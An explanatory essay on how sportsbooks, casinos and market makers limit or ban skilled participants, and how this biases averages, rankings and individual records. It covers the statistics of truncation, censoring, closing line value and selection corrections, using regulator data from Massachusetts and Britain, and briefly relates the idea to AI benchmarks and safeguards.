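# How excluding skilled participants distorts measured performance

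## What it means for a venue to exclude skilled participants

Some businesses earn money by taking the other side of their customers' bets or trades, and many of them turn away skilled customers or keep their bets small. Sportsbooks, which take bets on sporting events, cut the stakes of people who beat their odds. Casinos stop card counters from playing blackjack. Market makers, which quote prices at which they will buy and sell a share or a currency, avoid traders who know more than they do, or charge them more. The recorded results of these businesses therefore come from a selected group and can mislead anyone who uses them to judge how skilled people are, how beatable a game is or how good a price is.

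In March 2024, a Massachusetts resident who works with models of sports outcomes complained to the state's gambling regulator that some betting platforms would accept no more than $5 at a time. The letter is one of many in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2024). Another writer said BetMGM accepted only 97 cents of a $100 bet that a college quarterback would go second in the NFL draft, at odds paying $6 for each $1 staked. The next day it would take $1.53. The same person recalled that earlier, during a losing period, some sportsbooks would take $1,000 on a single basketball player's statistics.

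Suppose a skilled bettor earns an average of five cents per dollar staked. A thousand $100 bets would earn the bettor $5,000. If the sportsbook limits the bettor to $5 per bet, a thousand bets would earn only $250, so the bettor has little reason to place even ten. The sportsbook's records from then on would contain almost no evidence of the bettor's skill.

The letters are complaints, and a recent winner may only have been lucky. One writer, whom two sportsbooks had limited to less than $10 a bet, admitted not yet knowing whether the wins came from luck or skill. But the regulator later asked the operators for their own data, and its analysis, in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), supports the general pattern the writers described. Customers who consistently got better odds than the final odds before the event were more likely to have their limits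 lowered, while other customers were more likely to have them raised.

A *venue* is any place where people or machines produce a performance and someone records it, such as a sportsbook, a casino table or a test. *Exclusion* is any rule or decision that removes participants, or limits their participation, because they are skilled or seem to be. Defector's *The Government Is Letting Sports Books Screw You* retells a Washington Post story about Beau Wagner, who won $50,000 on a $1,000 bet that one basketball player would be the top scorer in a game. A week later, DraftKings would take at most $3.63 from him. At a payout of about 50 to 1, roughly one in fifty people making such bets at random would win, so the win is poor evidence of skill. DraftKings would not comment and may have had other reasons for the limit.

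Sportsbooks also encourage losing customers to bet more. Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, describe how Pearson, a reporter, lost $10,000 while imitating a compulsive gambler. DraftKings invited Pearson to its VIP programme after one week.

### Why the house loses to skill

A sportsbook sells bets at odds it sets itself. Decimal odds give the amount that a winning bet returns for each unit staked, the stake included. Their inverse is the *implied probability*, the chance of winning at which the bet would break even:

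implied probability = 1 ÷ decimal odds, so odds of 1.91 imply 1 ÷ 1.91 = 52.4%.

In a match between two equal teams, fair odds would be 2.00 on each. If the sportsbook offers 1.91 on each, the two implied probabilities add up to 104.7%, and the excess over 100% is its margin. A customer who picks by coin toss gets back an average of 0.5 × 1.91, or 95.5 cents on the dollar. A customer who bets only when the odds look wrong, and wins 55% of the time at these odds, gets back an average of 0.55 × 1.91, or about $1.05, so the sportsbook loses money.

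This can happen to a sportsbook that prices well on the whole, because it posts a great many odds and a skilled bettor needs only the few that are wrong. One of the Massachusetts writers described using public information to bet on baseball at FanDuel before the company had adjusted its odds, and considered the resulting limit fair. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, told investors, in remarks quoted by Defector, "People who are doing this for profit are not the players we want." Legal Sports Report's *10-K Notes* excerpts an annual filing that attributes the danger to a very small group of syndicates, algorithmic bettors and people hunting for pricing errors. But Nakisha Skinner, one of the Massachusetts commissioners, said the public comments pointed to ordinary, recreational customers whom operators had limited simply for winning, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's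 *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

A casino relies on the *house edge*, the share of each bet that it expects to keep in the long run. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, a bet on one number pays 35 to 1 where 36 to 1 would be fair, so the edge is 1/37, or 2.7%. With a sound wheel, nothing a player knows can change that. Knowledge can help in blackjack, where players and dealer each try to get as close to 21 as they can without going over. *Dealing With Card-Counters* (Rose, 2002) explains that the casino's advantage comes from the order of play, because the player acts first and loses by going over 21 even if the dealer then does the same. But successive hands come from the same pack, so the chances shift as cards leave it. A remaining pack rich in tens and aces favours the player, partly because a two-card 21 pays the player a bonus that the dealer does not get. A card counter keeps a running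 tally of high and low cards, bets little while the pack favours the house, and raises the bet when it favours the player.

During those short stretches, the casino is at a small statistical disadvantage. Rose, who has worked as an expert witness or consultant in card-counting cases, including for a player, doubts that counters have ever bankrupted a well-run casino.

For a market maker, the margin is the gap between two prices. Suppose a firm buys a share at $99 and sells it at $101 when the best public estimate of its value is $100. It earns $1 from each customer who trades for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash for a house. If a trader who knows that the share will soon be worth $105 buys it at $101, the firm loses $4. That loss cancels the profit from four ordinary trades, so the firm earns nothing if one order in five comes from such a trader.

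Whoever quotes a price loses money when the people who accept it know more. Economists call this loss *adverse selection*. A market maker can refuse such traders if it can recognise them. Otherwise, it has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices for everybody, so ordinary customers pay for its losses to informed ones. If it buys at $98 and sells at $102, it earns $2 on each ordinary order, loses $3 on each informed one, and breaks even when two orders in five are informed.

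Sportsbooks face the same problem. Blackjack is a slightly less exact match, because the dealer can see the same cards as the card counter. The casino is vulnerable because its rules fix the payouts even though the player's chances of winning change as cards are dealt.

### Venues that only match participants

A lottery pays prizes out of ticket sales. A parimutuel operator, common at racetracks, pools the stakes on a race, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners. Rose observes that neither kind of operator cares who wins.

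Betting exchanges extend this indifference to bets at quoted odds. Betfair, the largest, pairs each customer who backs an outcome with another who bets against it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a Germany–Italy football match in which one customer bets £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3 and the customer who posted that offer puts up £3.30. Betfair holds the £4.30, pays it to whoever is right, and takes a commission on the winnings, typically 2%. If the backer knows something about the Italian team, the customer who posted the offer, rather than Betfair, bears the loss from adverse selection.

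Customers who offer odds also collect the margin. The odds in Whelan's example were 1.93 for Germany, 3.9 for the draw and 4.3 for Italy, and their implied probabilities add up to 100.7%. Customers who accept odds like these can expect to lose about 0.7% of their stakes, before commission, to the customers who offer them.

An exchange therefore has less reason than a sportsbook to exclude winners, though it has some, because it needs people who are willing to lose. Betfair has at times charged its most successful customers extra. A company that takes the other side of its customers' bets doesn't have to exclude anyone either. Defector reports that Circa, a Las Vegas sportsbook, is known for giving all its customers the same limits, such as $3,000 on the winner of a baseball game, with repeat bets allowed. In September 2025, a consultant told the Massachusetts regulator that the best solution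 to limiting was to let in exchanges, prediction markets and sportsbooks that cater to skilled bettors (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*).

### Four forms of exclusion

A venue can exclude skilled participants by banning them, capping the size of their bets or trades, giving them worse terms, or redesigning the game for everyone so that skill earns less.

A ban is the clearest form of exclusion. Nevada casinos may bar a player for counting cards or even, Rose adds, just for winning. The resulting data are *truncated*, meaning that the hands the player would have gone on to play are missing and the remaining data don't show how many there would have been.

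A participant whose bets are capped stays in the data. House rules give sportsbooks nearly unlimited freedom to set caps. FanDuel's rules in Massachusetts allow bets from nine cents to $5 million and let the company set a different maximum for each customer. Some caps apply to winnings. Canadian Thoroughbred's *When would a player bet a $1.90 exactor?* describes a bus driver who won $25,000 in 18 months at bet365 and afterwards could win no more than $20 on a horse to finish first, which at 50 to 1 meant a stake of 40 cents. An Australian casino required one blackjack player to bet exactly A$25 a hand. That rule defeats card counting, because a counter profits by raising the bet at the right moment.

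Capped data are *censored*, meaning that the case is present but its value stops at a limit. The $100 bet on the draft appears among BetMGM's accepted bets as 97 cents, so a reader could conclude only that the customer wanted to stake at least 97 cents. A cap of zero amounts to a ban. Wiggin, a law firm summarising British regulatory data, reports that 19.15% of restricted accounts had lost their betting facilities without formal closure, a group that includes accounts with a limit of zero.

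Worse terms are harder to see from outside. One Massachusetts bettor wrote that Fanatics, besides capping most bets at $10, had withdrawn all promotions and took so long to accept a bet that betting during a game was nearly impossible. A market maker does much the same when it quotes a known expert a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. Such terms can lower a skilled person's recorded return without reducing the size of any bet in the data, because the person no longer gets bonuses or the price worsens before the bet goes through.

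A casino can redesign the game for everyone at the table, for example by shuffling after only a few hands. An official at the Massachusetts regulator also mentioned splitting the deck in half. Shuffling more often costs the house money too, because nobody bets while the dealer shuffles. The resulting data are complete and describe the new game accurately, but they cannot show how a card counter would have done at the old one.

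Bans and caps cause *selection bias*, the error that arises when the chance of being in the data depends on the thing being measured. A casino bars players for skill, so the remaining hands come from players who are weaker, on average, than all those who walked in. Barring players at random would leave fewer hands on record but would not bias them.

### Three things a record can measure

The harm done by excluding skilled participants depends on whether someone is using the betting data to estimate one participant's skill, the skill of a whole population, or the quality of the venue's own prices or tests.

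For a single bettor, the main problem may be too little evidence. If the bettor places the same bets at $5 that they would have placed at $100, their percentage return is still right on average and only their dollar profit is misleading. But the record may contain very few bets. A Connecticut bettor whom four sportsbooks had limited complained of an email from Fanatics, apparently about the limit, that came after 14 bets. That is too few to distinguish someone who picks winners of evenly matched contests 55% of the time from someone who tosses a coin. The skilled bettor would expect 7.7 wins and the coin-tosser 7, and chance commonly moves either total by about two.

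The measured performance of a population depends on who remains in it and how much each person can stake. If a sportsbook limits how much winners can bet while encouraging losers to keep betting, a disproportionate share of the money staked will come from losers, whatever the true spread of skill among its customers. The distortion is larger when measured in dollars than in number of customers, because a limited winner still counts as one customer but stakes very little.

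Restricting skilled bettors may or may not make a sportsbook's odds less accurate. The sportsbook may learn as much from a $5 bet by someone it knows to be skilled as from a $500 one, so a cap on bet size can ruin the bettor's record but leave the odds about as accurate as before. If it bans the bettor, it loses that information. Outsiders who judge the odds by the company's profits can also be misled, because accurate odds open to everyone can earn the same margin as careless odds open only to people who won't notice the mistakes. Similarly, a blackjack table with no long-run winners may be unbeatable, or the casino may have removed everyone who could beat it, and win rates alone are not enough to tell which.

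AI models also build records in venues. Developers and outside testers score them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and companies deploy them with safeguards that block some kinds of work. The question is whether rules that keep capable models out of those venues, or restrict what they can do there, distort their measured performance the way a stake limit distorts a bettor's, and where the comparison fails.

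## How exclusion biases averages, rankings and individual records

A sportsbook that bans its few best customers may hardly change its customers' average skill, because a small group has little influence on an average that weights everyone equally. But the ban can sharply lower an average weighted by dollars bet, and it can remove all evidence of how good the best bettors are.

### Removing the top 1%

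Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits many human traits, such as height. The standard deviation measures its spread: about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If a venue removes everyone above some cutoff, the formula for a truncated normal distribution gives the new mean:

mean of those who remain = μ − σ × φ(c) ÷ Φ(c)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation before the removal, c is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, and Φ(c) is the share of people below it. If the top 1% are removed, c is 2.326, φ(c) is 0.0267 and Φ(c) is 0.99, so the mean falls by 0.0267 ÷ 0.99, or 0.027 standard deviations. On an IQ-style scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the average would drop to 99.6.

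The standard deviation shrinks by only about 3%, so someone who checked both the average and the spread probably wouldn't notice the removal. But the highest score among 10,000 people would typically be about 158 on the IQ-like scale before the removal, and after it nobody scores above 135.

A ranking of the remaining people still has them in the right order, but the person at the top was 101st before the exclusions. If the venue caps stakes instead of banning people, a ranking by profit can also be in the wrong order. The skilled bettor in the earlier example made $250 under a $5 limit and would rank below someone who made $1,000 by earning only 1% on a thousand $100 bets.

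Suppose the top 1% by skill would have placed 20% of all the money, and that stakes are unrelated to skill among everyone else. The top 1% are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the money-weighted average skill before the ban is 0.2 × 2.67 − 0.8 × 0.027, or 0.51. After the ban it is −0.027, a fall of about 0.54, which is twenty times the fall in the ordinary average. Each fall equals the gap between the excluded people and the rest, 2.69 standard deviations, multiplied by the excluded people's share of the average, which is 1% when counting heads and 20% when counting money. A severe cap has nearly the same effect as a ban, since cutting the top group's stakes to a twentieth of their former size would still lower the money-weighted average by about 0.5.

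### Closing accounts after a win

These calculations assume that the venue can observe skill directly. Usually it can observe only results, and a rule based on results can distort a record even when nobody has any skill.

Suppose customers bet $1 at a time on coin tosses at fair odds. The sportsbook closes an account after the first bet if that bet wins, and after the second bet otherwise.

| Results | Share of accounts | Staked | Profit | Return |
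|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/2 | $1 | $1 | +100% |
| Loss, then win | 1/4 | $2 | $0 | 0% |
| Loss, then loss | 1/4 | $2 | −$2 | −100% |

The average of the accounts' returns is ½ × 100% + ¼ × 0% − ¼ × 100%, or +25%. But 400 accounts would stake $600 in total and make no profit, because 200 would win $1 each and 100 would lose $2 each. The pooled return, total profit divided by total stakes, is zero, as it should be for fair bets.

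The two figures differ because the average of returns counts every account equally, however many bets it contains. An account that wins its first bet closes at +100%, before a second bet can lower its return, while one that loses can bet again and recover. Half the accounts therefore end in profit. If every customer made two bets, only a quarter would, because half of the early winners would lose their second bet and break even.

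Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. An account is the simplest case, with only one option. Applied to it, the formula is:

bias = − covariance of average return and number of bets ÷ expected number of bets

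The covariance is negative when accounts with higher returns have fewer bets. In the example, it is −0.375 and the expected number of bets is 1.5, so the bias is +0.25, matching the 25% above. The bias would be larger if the sportsbook kept each account open until its first win, however long that took. The accounts would then show an average win rate of 69% on a fair coin.

The pooled return avoids this bias because of Wald's identity. If the rule for closing accounts uses only past results, expected total profit equals the average profit per bet times the expected number of bets. When the bets are fair, expected total profit is therefore zero no matter when the sportsbook closes the account.

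This protection weakens once customers differ in skill. Suppose half of them win 60% of their even-money bets and half win 40%, so the average customer has no edge. Under the same closing rule, the stronger customers make 1.4 bets on average and the weaker ones 1.6. The pooled return is now −1.3%, because the weaker customers place more of the bets, while the average of the accounts' returns is +24%. The pooled return therefore slightly understates how well customers bet, and the average of the accounts' returns greatly overstates it.

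The accounts that survive the first bet are misleading in the other direction. In the coin-toss example, they finish with an average return of −50%, though their owners are as good as everyone else. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests several versions of an online service and drops any whose average revenue never crosses a set threshold. The measured averages of the dropped versions are too low, even though such tests overstate revenue on the whole. An analyst who knows only about the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the dropped versions are even worse than they looked. By the same reasoning, if a sportsbook limits customers for their results, those it never limits may look less skilled than they are.

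A similar mistake misled basketball researchers for decades. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, consider someone who tosses a coin three times and writes down the result of each toss that follows a head. Six of the eight possible sequences give at least one toss to write down, and the proportion of heads among those tosses, averaged over the six sequences, is 5/12 rather than 1/2. Pooling the written tosses from all the sequences gives the correct proportion, four heads in eight. With 100 tosses, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is only about 35%. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) did not allow for this bias when they compared players' success after a run of hits with their success after a run of misses and concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, the same data showed significant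 streak shooting.

### Telling skill from luck

A venue that excludes people for good results also excludes lucky people, and results take a long time to tell the two apart. At even odds, each $1 bet wins or loses a dollar, so the standard deviation of a single result is about $1. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an average, is 1 ÷ √n after n bets. A common test of skill asks for an average at least two standard errors above zero. For a bettor who earns 3% per bet, that requires:

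2 ÷ √n = 0.03, so n = (2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 4,400 bets

At ten bets a week, this takes about eight and a half years. Even then, the bettor has only an even chance of passing, because the expected result is exactly at the passing threshold. An 80% chance of passing would require about 9,000 bets.

Suppose a sportsbook offers fair even-money odds to 10,000 customers, of whom 100 have a 3% edge and the rest have none. If it bans everyone who wins at least 60 of their first 100 bets, without waiting for a longer record, it will ban about 280 people with no edge and only five or six of the skilled ones.

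A sportsbook's normal margin reduces the number of lucky customers a ban catches. At the decimal odds of 1.91 from the earlier example, customers who pick at random lose 4.5% on average. A ban on everyone who was at least 20% ahead after 100 bets would catch about 60 of them, along with about four customers who had a 3% edge after the margin. After 4,400 bets, hardly any random picker would be 3% ahead. A long record can therefore identify skill, but a sportsbook that bans people after 100 bets prevents them from building one. Sportsbooks also have quicker evidence of skill, such as whether a customer regularly gets better odds than the final ones.

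Noise in results also weakens the effect of banning the top 1%. Suppose results and skill both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The 1% of bettors with the best results then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in results but only 0.8 in skill. Banning them lowers the average skill of the remaining bettors by 0.008 standard deviations. It removes only about 7% of the bettors whose skill is three standard deviations above the mean, so most of the upper tail remains.

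Luck strongly influences rankings of short records. Among 100 bettors with no edge and equally long records, the best record will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above zero. Such a record would pass the two-standard-error test, which is designed for one bettor chosen in advance.

### Weighting the people who remain

Statisticians can correct for missing people in several ways, each of which replaces the missing data with an assumption. The simplest is to weight each person in the sample by 1 divided by their probability of being included, so that people who were less likely to be included count more. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a paper on research that uses genetic differences to study the causes of disease, gives the example of someone who had a 20% chance of entering the sample. That person counts five times, once for themselves and four times for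 similar people who are missing.

Suppose a sportsbook has 900 recreational customers who lose 5% on average and 100 skilled ones who gain 5%. The true average is −4%. If the sportsbook keeps all the recreational customers but only 20 of the skilled ones, the recorded average is −4.8%. Counting each of those 20 five times brings the average back to −4%.

This works only if the 20 resemble the 80 who left. If the sportsbook kept the least successful of the skilled customers, counting each of them five times would make the estimate too low. The analyst has to assume that, among people who look alike in the data, exclusion is unrelated to performance. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Charles Manski, an economist who has studied missing data for decades, argues that it is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are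 Underdetermined*, 2026). It is especially doubtful when a venue excludes people for performing well.

Weighting fails if some group has no chance of inclusion. If the sportsbook bans all 100 skilled customers, there is nobody left to count more heavily, and the weight would be 1 divided by zero. Recording more bets by the other 900 would measure their losses more precisely but provide no information about the banned customers. About a fifth of restricted British accounts can no longer be used to bet at all. Similarly, a task that an AI model's safeguards always block is missing from the model's results.

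*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that exclusion biases estimates for systems that learn from their own logs, such as a film recommender that never shows certain films. The error in the weighted estimate comes from the rewards of the choices the system never made, and remains even with unlimited data. In one example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and the method in effect counts each missing choice as zero, the best possible reward. It can then rank a policy worth −0.7 above one worth −0.1 if at least 60% of the worse policy's choices never appear in the log.

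An analyst can describe only the people who had some chance of inclusion. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating decisions from logged data, points out that this usually changes the population being described, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the excluded bettors. The analyst can also extrapolate from similar people who remain, but the estimate's reliability depends on how closely they resemble the excluded people. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a more cautious method that assumes only that outcomes change smoothly from one kind of case to the next, and calculates a range of possible answers.

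A sportsbook that wanted to measure its customers' skill could avoid the problem by randomly choosing 5% of the accounts it meant to ban and leaving them open on normal terms. Each would then represent 20 of those accounts, and the missing-at-random assumption would hold by design. The estimate would be noisy because a few accounts would have large weights, but more data would improve it.

### Heckman's two-step correction

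Economists who study wages face a similar problem, because they can record wages only for people who have jobs. Heckman proposed a correction that does not assume the missing people resemble the included ones in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1979). It uses two equations. One predicts the outcome, such as a wage or a betting return, from a person's recorded traits. The other predicts whether the person appears in the data. Each has an error term for everything the traits leave out.

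If the two error terms are correlated, the people in the data are a biased group even after the analyst allows for their traits. Bettors who do better than their traits would suggest, for example, may be less likely to keep their accounts. If both errors follow a bell curve, the resulting bias for each person is proportional to:

λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the person's probability of inclusion, and z is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the distribution below it. This is the same ratio as in the formula for removing the top 1%. It is 0.027 for someone with a 99% chance of inclusion, 0.80 at 50% and 1.40 at 20%.

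The first step is to estimate each person's probability of inclusion, using the traits of both the included and the missing people, and to calculate λ from that probability. The second is an ordinary regression on the included people, with λ added as an explanatory variable. If selection does not bias the results, the coefficient on λ should be close to zero. Heckman tried the method on a 1967 survey of 1,735 married women aged 30 to 44. He found that selection bias was important in estimates of how much the women worked, but he found little sign of it in estimates of their hourly wages.

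The first step requires a record of the missing people. A sportsbook's list of closed accounts would be enough, but a casino's log of dealt hands would work only if the analyst knew the chances of exclusion from another source. The correction also relies on the assumption of a bell curve, most heavily for people who had almost no chance of being included.

In practice, Heckman's correction also needs a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. Without one, the correction term λ may be nearly a linear combination of traits already in the regression, and the analyst cannot separate their effects. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimator can perform poorly in that case, and proposes a model that doesn't need such a variable. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000)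 reviews simulation studies of the method and recommends checking for this overlap before choosing an estimator. For betting, a suitable variable might be a state law that forbade sportsbooks to limit winners, provided that bettors in that state were otherwise no better or worse than bettors elsewhere.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski's approach starts by assuming nothing about the missing people. Suppose a sportsbook has records for 900 of its 1,000 customers, and 30% of those 900 are in profit. If none of the missing 100 would have made a profit, the share for all customers is 27%. If all 100 would have, it is 37%. The true share must lie between these two figures, a range of ten percentage points, which equals the share of customers who are missing. Adding more customers would not narrow the range if the sportsbook kept excluding one in ten.

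Bounds on an average also depend on how extreme the missing values could be. At even odds, a return must lie between −100% and +100%. If the 900 recorded customers lost 5% on average, the average for all 1,000 lies between −14.5% and +5.5%. If a quantity has no upper limit, the missing values could raise the average by any amount, so the average has no upper bound.

Ranges like these can be too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later judged its values too large to be useful. Manski narrows such ranges by adding assumptions one at a time and showing what each contributes, while accepting that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. For instance, if the excluded bettors would have done at least as well on average as those who stayed, the range of −14.5% to +5.5% narrows to −5% to +5.5%. That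 assumption is plausible for a sportsbook that bans people for winning, but less so if it also bans them for other reasons, such as breaking its bonus rules.

Combining several groups can also help. In Manski's example, three doctors' records show that their patients' chance of survival is between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%, respectively. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. An analyst could do the same with three sportsbooks, but would have to assume that they attract equally skilled customers. That may be false, because a sportsbook known for accepting winners probably attracts more of them.

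Bounds on a share of money can be much wider than bounds on a share of customers. If the missing customers are 1% of the total but would have staked 20% of the money, the possible range is one percentage point wide for the share of customers in profit and 20 points wide for the share of money staked by customers in profit.

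## How sportsbooks identify and limit winning bettors

It takes thousands of bets to tell a skilled bettor from a lucky one by results alone, and a sportsbook that waited that long would lose money to the skilled ones. Sportsbooks therefore also look at which bets a customer makes and when. If the bets suggest skill, sportsbooks usually lower the customer's maximum stake, and some later close the account.

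### From the default limit to a personal one

A new account normally starts with default limits, which vary with the bet. A sportsbook might take $10,000 on the winner of an NFL game but only $500 on one player's statistics, where its odds are less reliable. The *stake factor* is the fraction of the normal maximum that it allows a particular customer:

largest bet allowed = normal maximum × stake factor

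At a stake factor of 0.01, the customer can bet $100 on the game and $5 on the player. Multiplying by a stake factor probably explains odd maximums such as the 97 cents and $3.63 mentioned earlier. A factor of 0.5 would still allow bets of $5,000 and $250, so someone who bets $20 at a time would never notice it. Sportsbooks also set factors above the default to raise the limits of customers they want to bet more.

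Sportsbooks decide whose bets to limit. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Minimum and Maximum Wagers; Additional Wagering Requirements* lets them do so for any reason they consider necessary or appropriate.

Operators keep most of their methods secret. In April 2025, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked operators which statistics they used to change stake factors, whether they used artificial intelligence to do so, and whether limited customers could regain their old limits. It promised to keep the answers confidential. Some reasons for limits became public in June 2026, when a new state rule forced sportsbooks to explain them to affected customers. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* describes notices from DraftKings, Fanatics and theScore Bet that mention arbitrage, attempts to exploit delays in live odds, and suspected coordination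 between bettors.

Arbitrage means betting on both sides of an event at sportsbooks whose odds differ. If one offers 2.10 on a tennis player and another offers 2.05 on the opponent, a bettor who stakes $49.40 on the first and $50.60 on the second gets back about $103.73 whoever wins. The bettor doesn't need to predict the winner, but at least one of the sportsbooks has offered odds that are too generous and can expect to lose money on such bets.

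Delays matter because odds on a game in progress lag slightly behind the play. A customer with a faster feed can back a team that has just scored before the odds change.

Most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw referred to "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions." This wording suggests that Fanatics judges customers partly by their resemblance or connection to people it has already limited. If so, Fanatics could limit a customer before they have much of a betting record.

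### Why closing line value works faster than results

*Closing line value* measures how much better a customer's odds were than the final odds before the event, which bettors call the closing line:

closing line value = odds taken ÷ closing odds − 1

Suppose a customer bets on a football team at 2.06, and the odds shorten to 2.00 by kick-off. The customer's odds are 3% higher than the closing odds, so the closing line value is 3%. If the closing odds are fair, the team has an even chance of winning, and the bet returns an average of 0.5 × 2.06, or $1.03 per dollar staked. The closing line value then equals the expected profit, which the sportsbook can calculate at kick-off.

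This measure is much less noisy than results. An even-money bet gains or loses 100% of the stake, whereas odds usually move by only a few per cent. Suppose a bettor's closing line value averages 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points from bet to bet. The average will be two standard errors above zero when:

2 × 5 ÷ √n = 3, so n = (2 × 5 ÷ 3)² ≈ 11 bets

A bettor with the same edge would need about 4,400 bets to show it through results, but only about 11 through closing line value. The required number of bets is proportional to the square of the spread, and the spread of closing line value is one-twentieth that of results. At ten bets a week, 11 bets take just over a week, while 4,400 take eight and a half years. The 5-point spread for closing line value is an assumption, but even a 10-point spread would require only about 44 bets.

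A sportsbook that uses closing line value instead of results also catches more skilled customers and fewer unskilled ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 customers, banning people for their results over 100 bets caught about 280 with no edge and only five or six of the 100 skilled ones. Suppose the sportsbook instead bans everyone whose closing line value averages more than 1.5 points over those bets. If the unskilled customers average zero, with the same standard deviation of 5 points per bet, this rule will catch nearly all of the skilled customers and only about 13 of the others.

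Very early limits are therefore less arbitrary than they may look. The Connecticut bettor mentioned earlier placed 14 bets, which were too few to judge by results but might have been enough to judge by closing line value.

The calculation assumes that the bets are independent and the closing odds are accurate. Eleven bets that all exploit the same news about an injured quarterback are closer to one piece of evidence than to eleven. When few people bet on an event, the closing odds may be little more accurate than the earlier ones. The measure can also be circular. If a sportsbook cuts its odds whenever a customer it considers skilled places a bet, that customer will tend to beat the closing line whether or not the bets are good.

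A customer can also beat the closing line and still lose money because of the sportsbook's margin. Suppose the closing odds on two evenly matched teams are 1.91 each, and a customer took 1.97 on one of them. The closing line value is about 3%, but the bet returns only 98.5 cents on the dollar on average. A sportsbook that limited everyone with a positive closing line value would turn away some customers it could expect to make a small profit from.

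### How many accounts sportsbooks limit

The best public figures come from two regulators that asked operators for their records. In December 2024, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked every licensed operator in the state how many registered customers it had. For each customer whose stake factor was above or below the default, it also asked for the factor, the closing line value and whether the customer had a VIP host, an employee who looks after favoured customers. Every operator replied. On average, they had limited 0.64% of accounts, though the percentage varied by operator.

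The British rate is much higher. Rhodes (2025), writing as chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, published the results of a similar request in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*. The request went to some of the largest online operators and covered most of the market. The operators had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons.

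The British figure includes closed accounts and bans from particular markets, such as horse racing, while the Massachusetts study looked only at stake factors. British operators had lowered the stake factor on 2.68% of active accounts, still about four times the Massachusetts rate. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the Massachusetts commission asked about registered customers, many of whom may have stopped betting, whereas Rhodes counted only active accounts.

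In both places, most of the reductions were large:

| Massachusetts: share of normal maximum | Limited accounts | Britain: share of normal maximum | Accounts with a lowered stake factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 12.7% | Under 1% | 22.41% |
| 1–24% | 57.6% | 1–9% | 36.22% |
| 25–49% | 11.9% | 10–49% | 29.43% |
| 50–74% | 14.3% | 50–89% | 7.50% |
| 75–99% | 3.4% | 90% to under 100% | 6.04% |

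The British percentages add up to 101.6%, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong. Even so, more than half of the British customers with a lowered stake factor could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum. In Massachusetts, about 82% of limited accounts could bet less than half of the normal maximum. But only 0.64% of accounts there were limited, and 12.7% of those had the most severe limits, which is about one account in 1,200.

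British operators also closed 51.69% of restricted accounts, or about 333,000. They lowered the stake factor on 62.17%, and Rhodes infers from the overlap that operators often lower a customer's stake factor first and close the account later. The data from such an account are censored when the stake factor is lowered and truncated when the account is closed. Several operators reported that they never close accounts for commercial reasons.

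Restriction rates are far higher in surveys of keen bettors. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* compares the official figure with the newspaper's own January 2025 survey, in which 31.8% of respondents had been restricted in the past year and 43.6% had been restricted at some time. Part of the difference is that the regulator counted accounts and the newspaper counted people. If every account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, someone with eight accounts would have a 30% chance of being restricted on at least one of them.

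Restrictions at different sportsbooks are unlikely to be independent, though, because a customer who worries one sportsbook will probably worry others. People who answer a racing newspaper's betting survey are also likely to bet more, and more carefully, than the average account holder, and those with a grievance about restrictions have an extra reason to reply. The survey may describe the newspaper's most engaged readers well, but it is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

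### Whether limits fall on winners

The Massachusetts study linked lowered limits to beating the closing line. It also found that customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, and that very few limited customers were VIPs. But the commission's public memo gives no figure for the strength of the link with closing line value, and it notes that other things probably affect stake factors too.

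The commission asked for the closing line value only of customers whose limits differed from the default, and for the rest it asked only how many there were. Its data can therefore show that customers with lowered limits beat the closing line more often than those with raised limits, but not how many customers beat the closing line and kept their normal limits.

The British data also cover unrestricted customers, but they measure profit rather than closing line value. Over the lifetime of the account, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Operators had restricted about 301,000 of the roughly 3.79 million accounts in profit (7.9%), and about 330,000 of the roughly 10.83 million in loss (about 3%).

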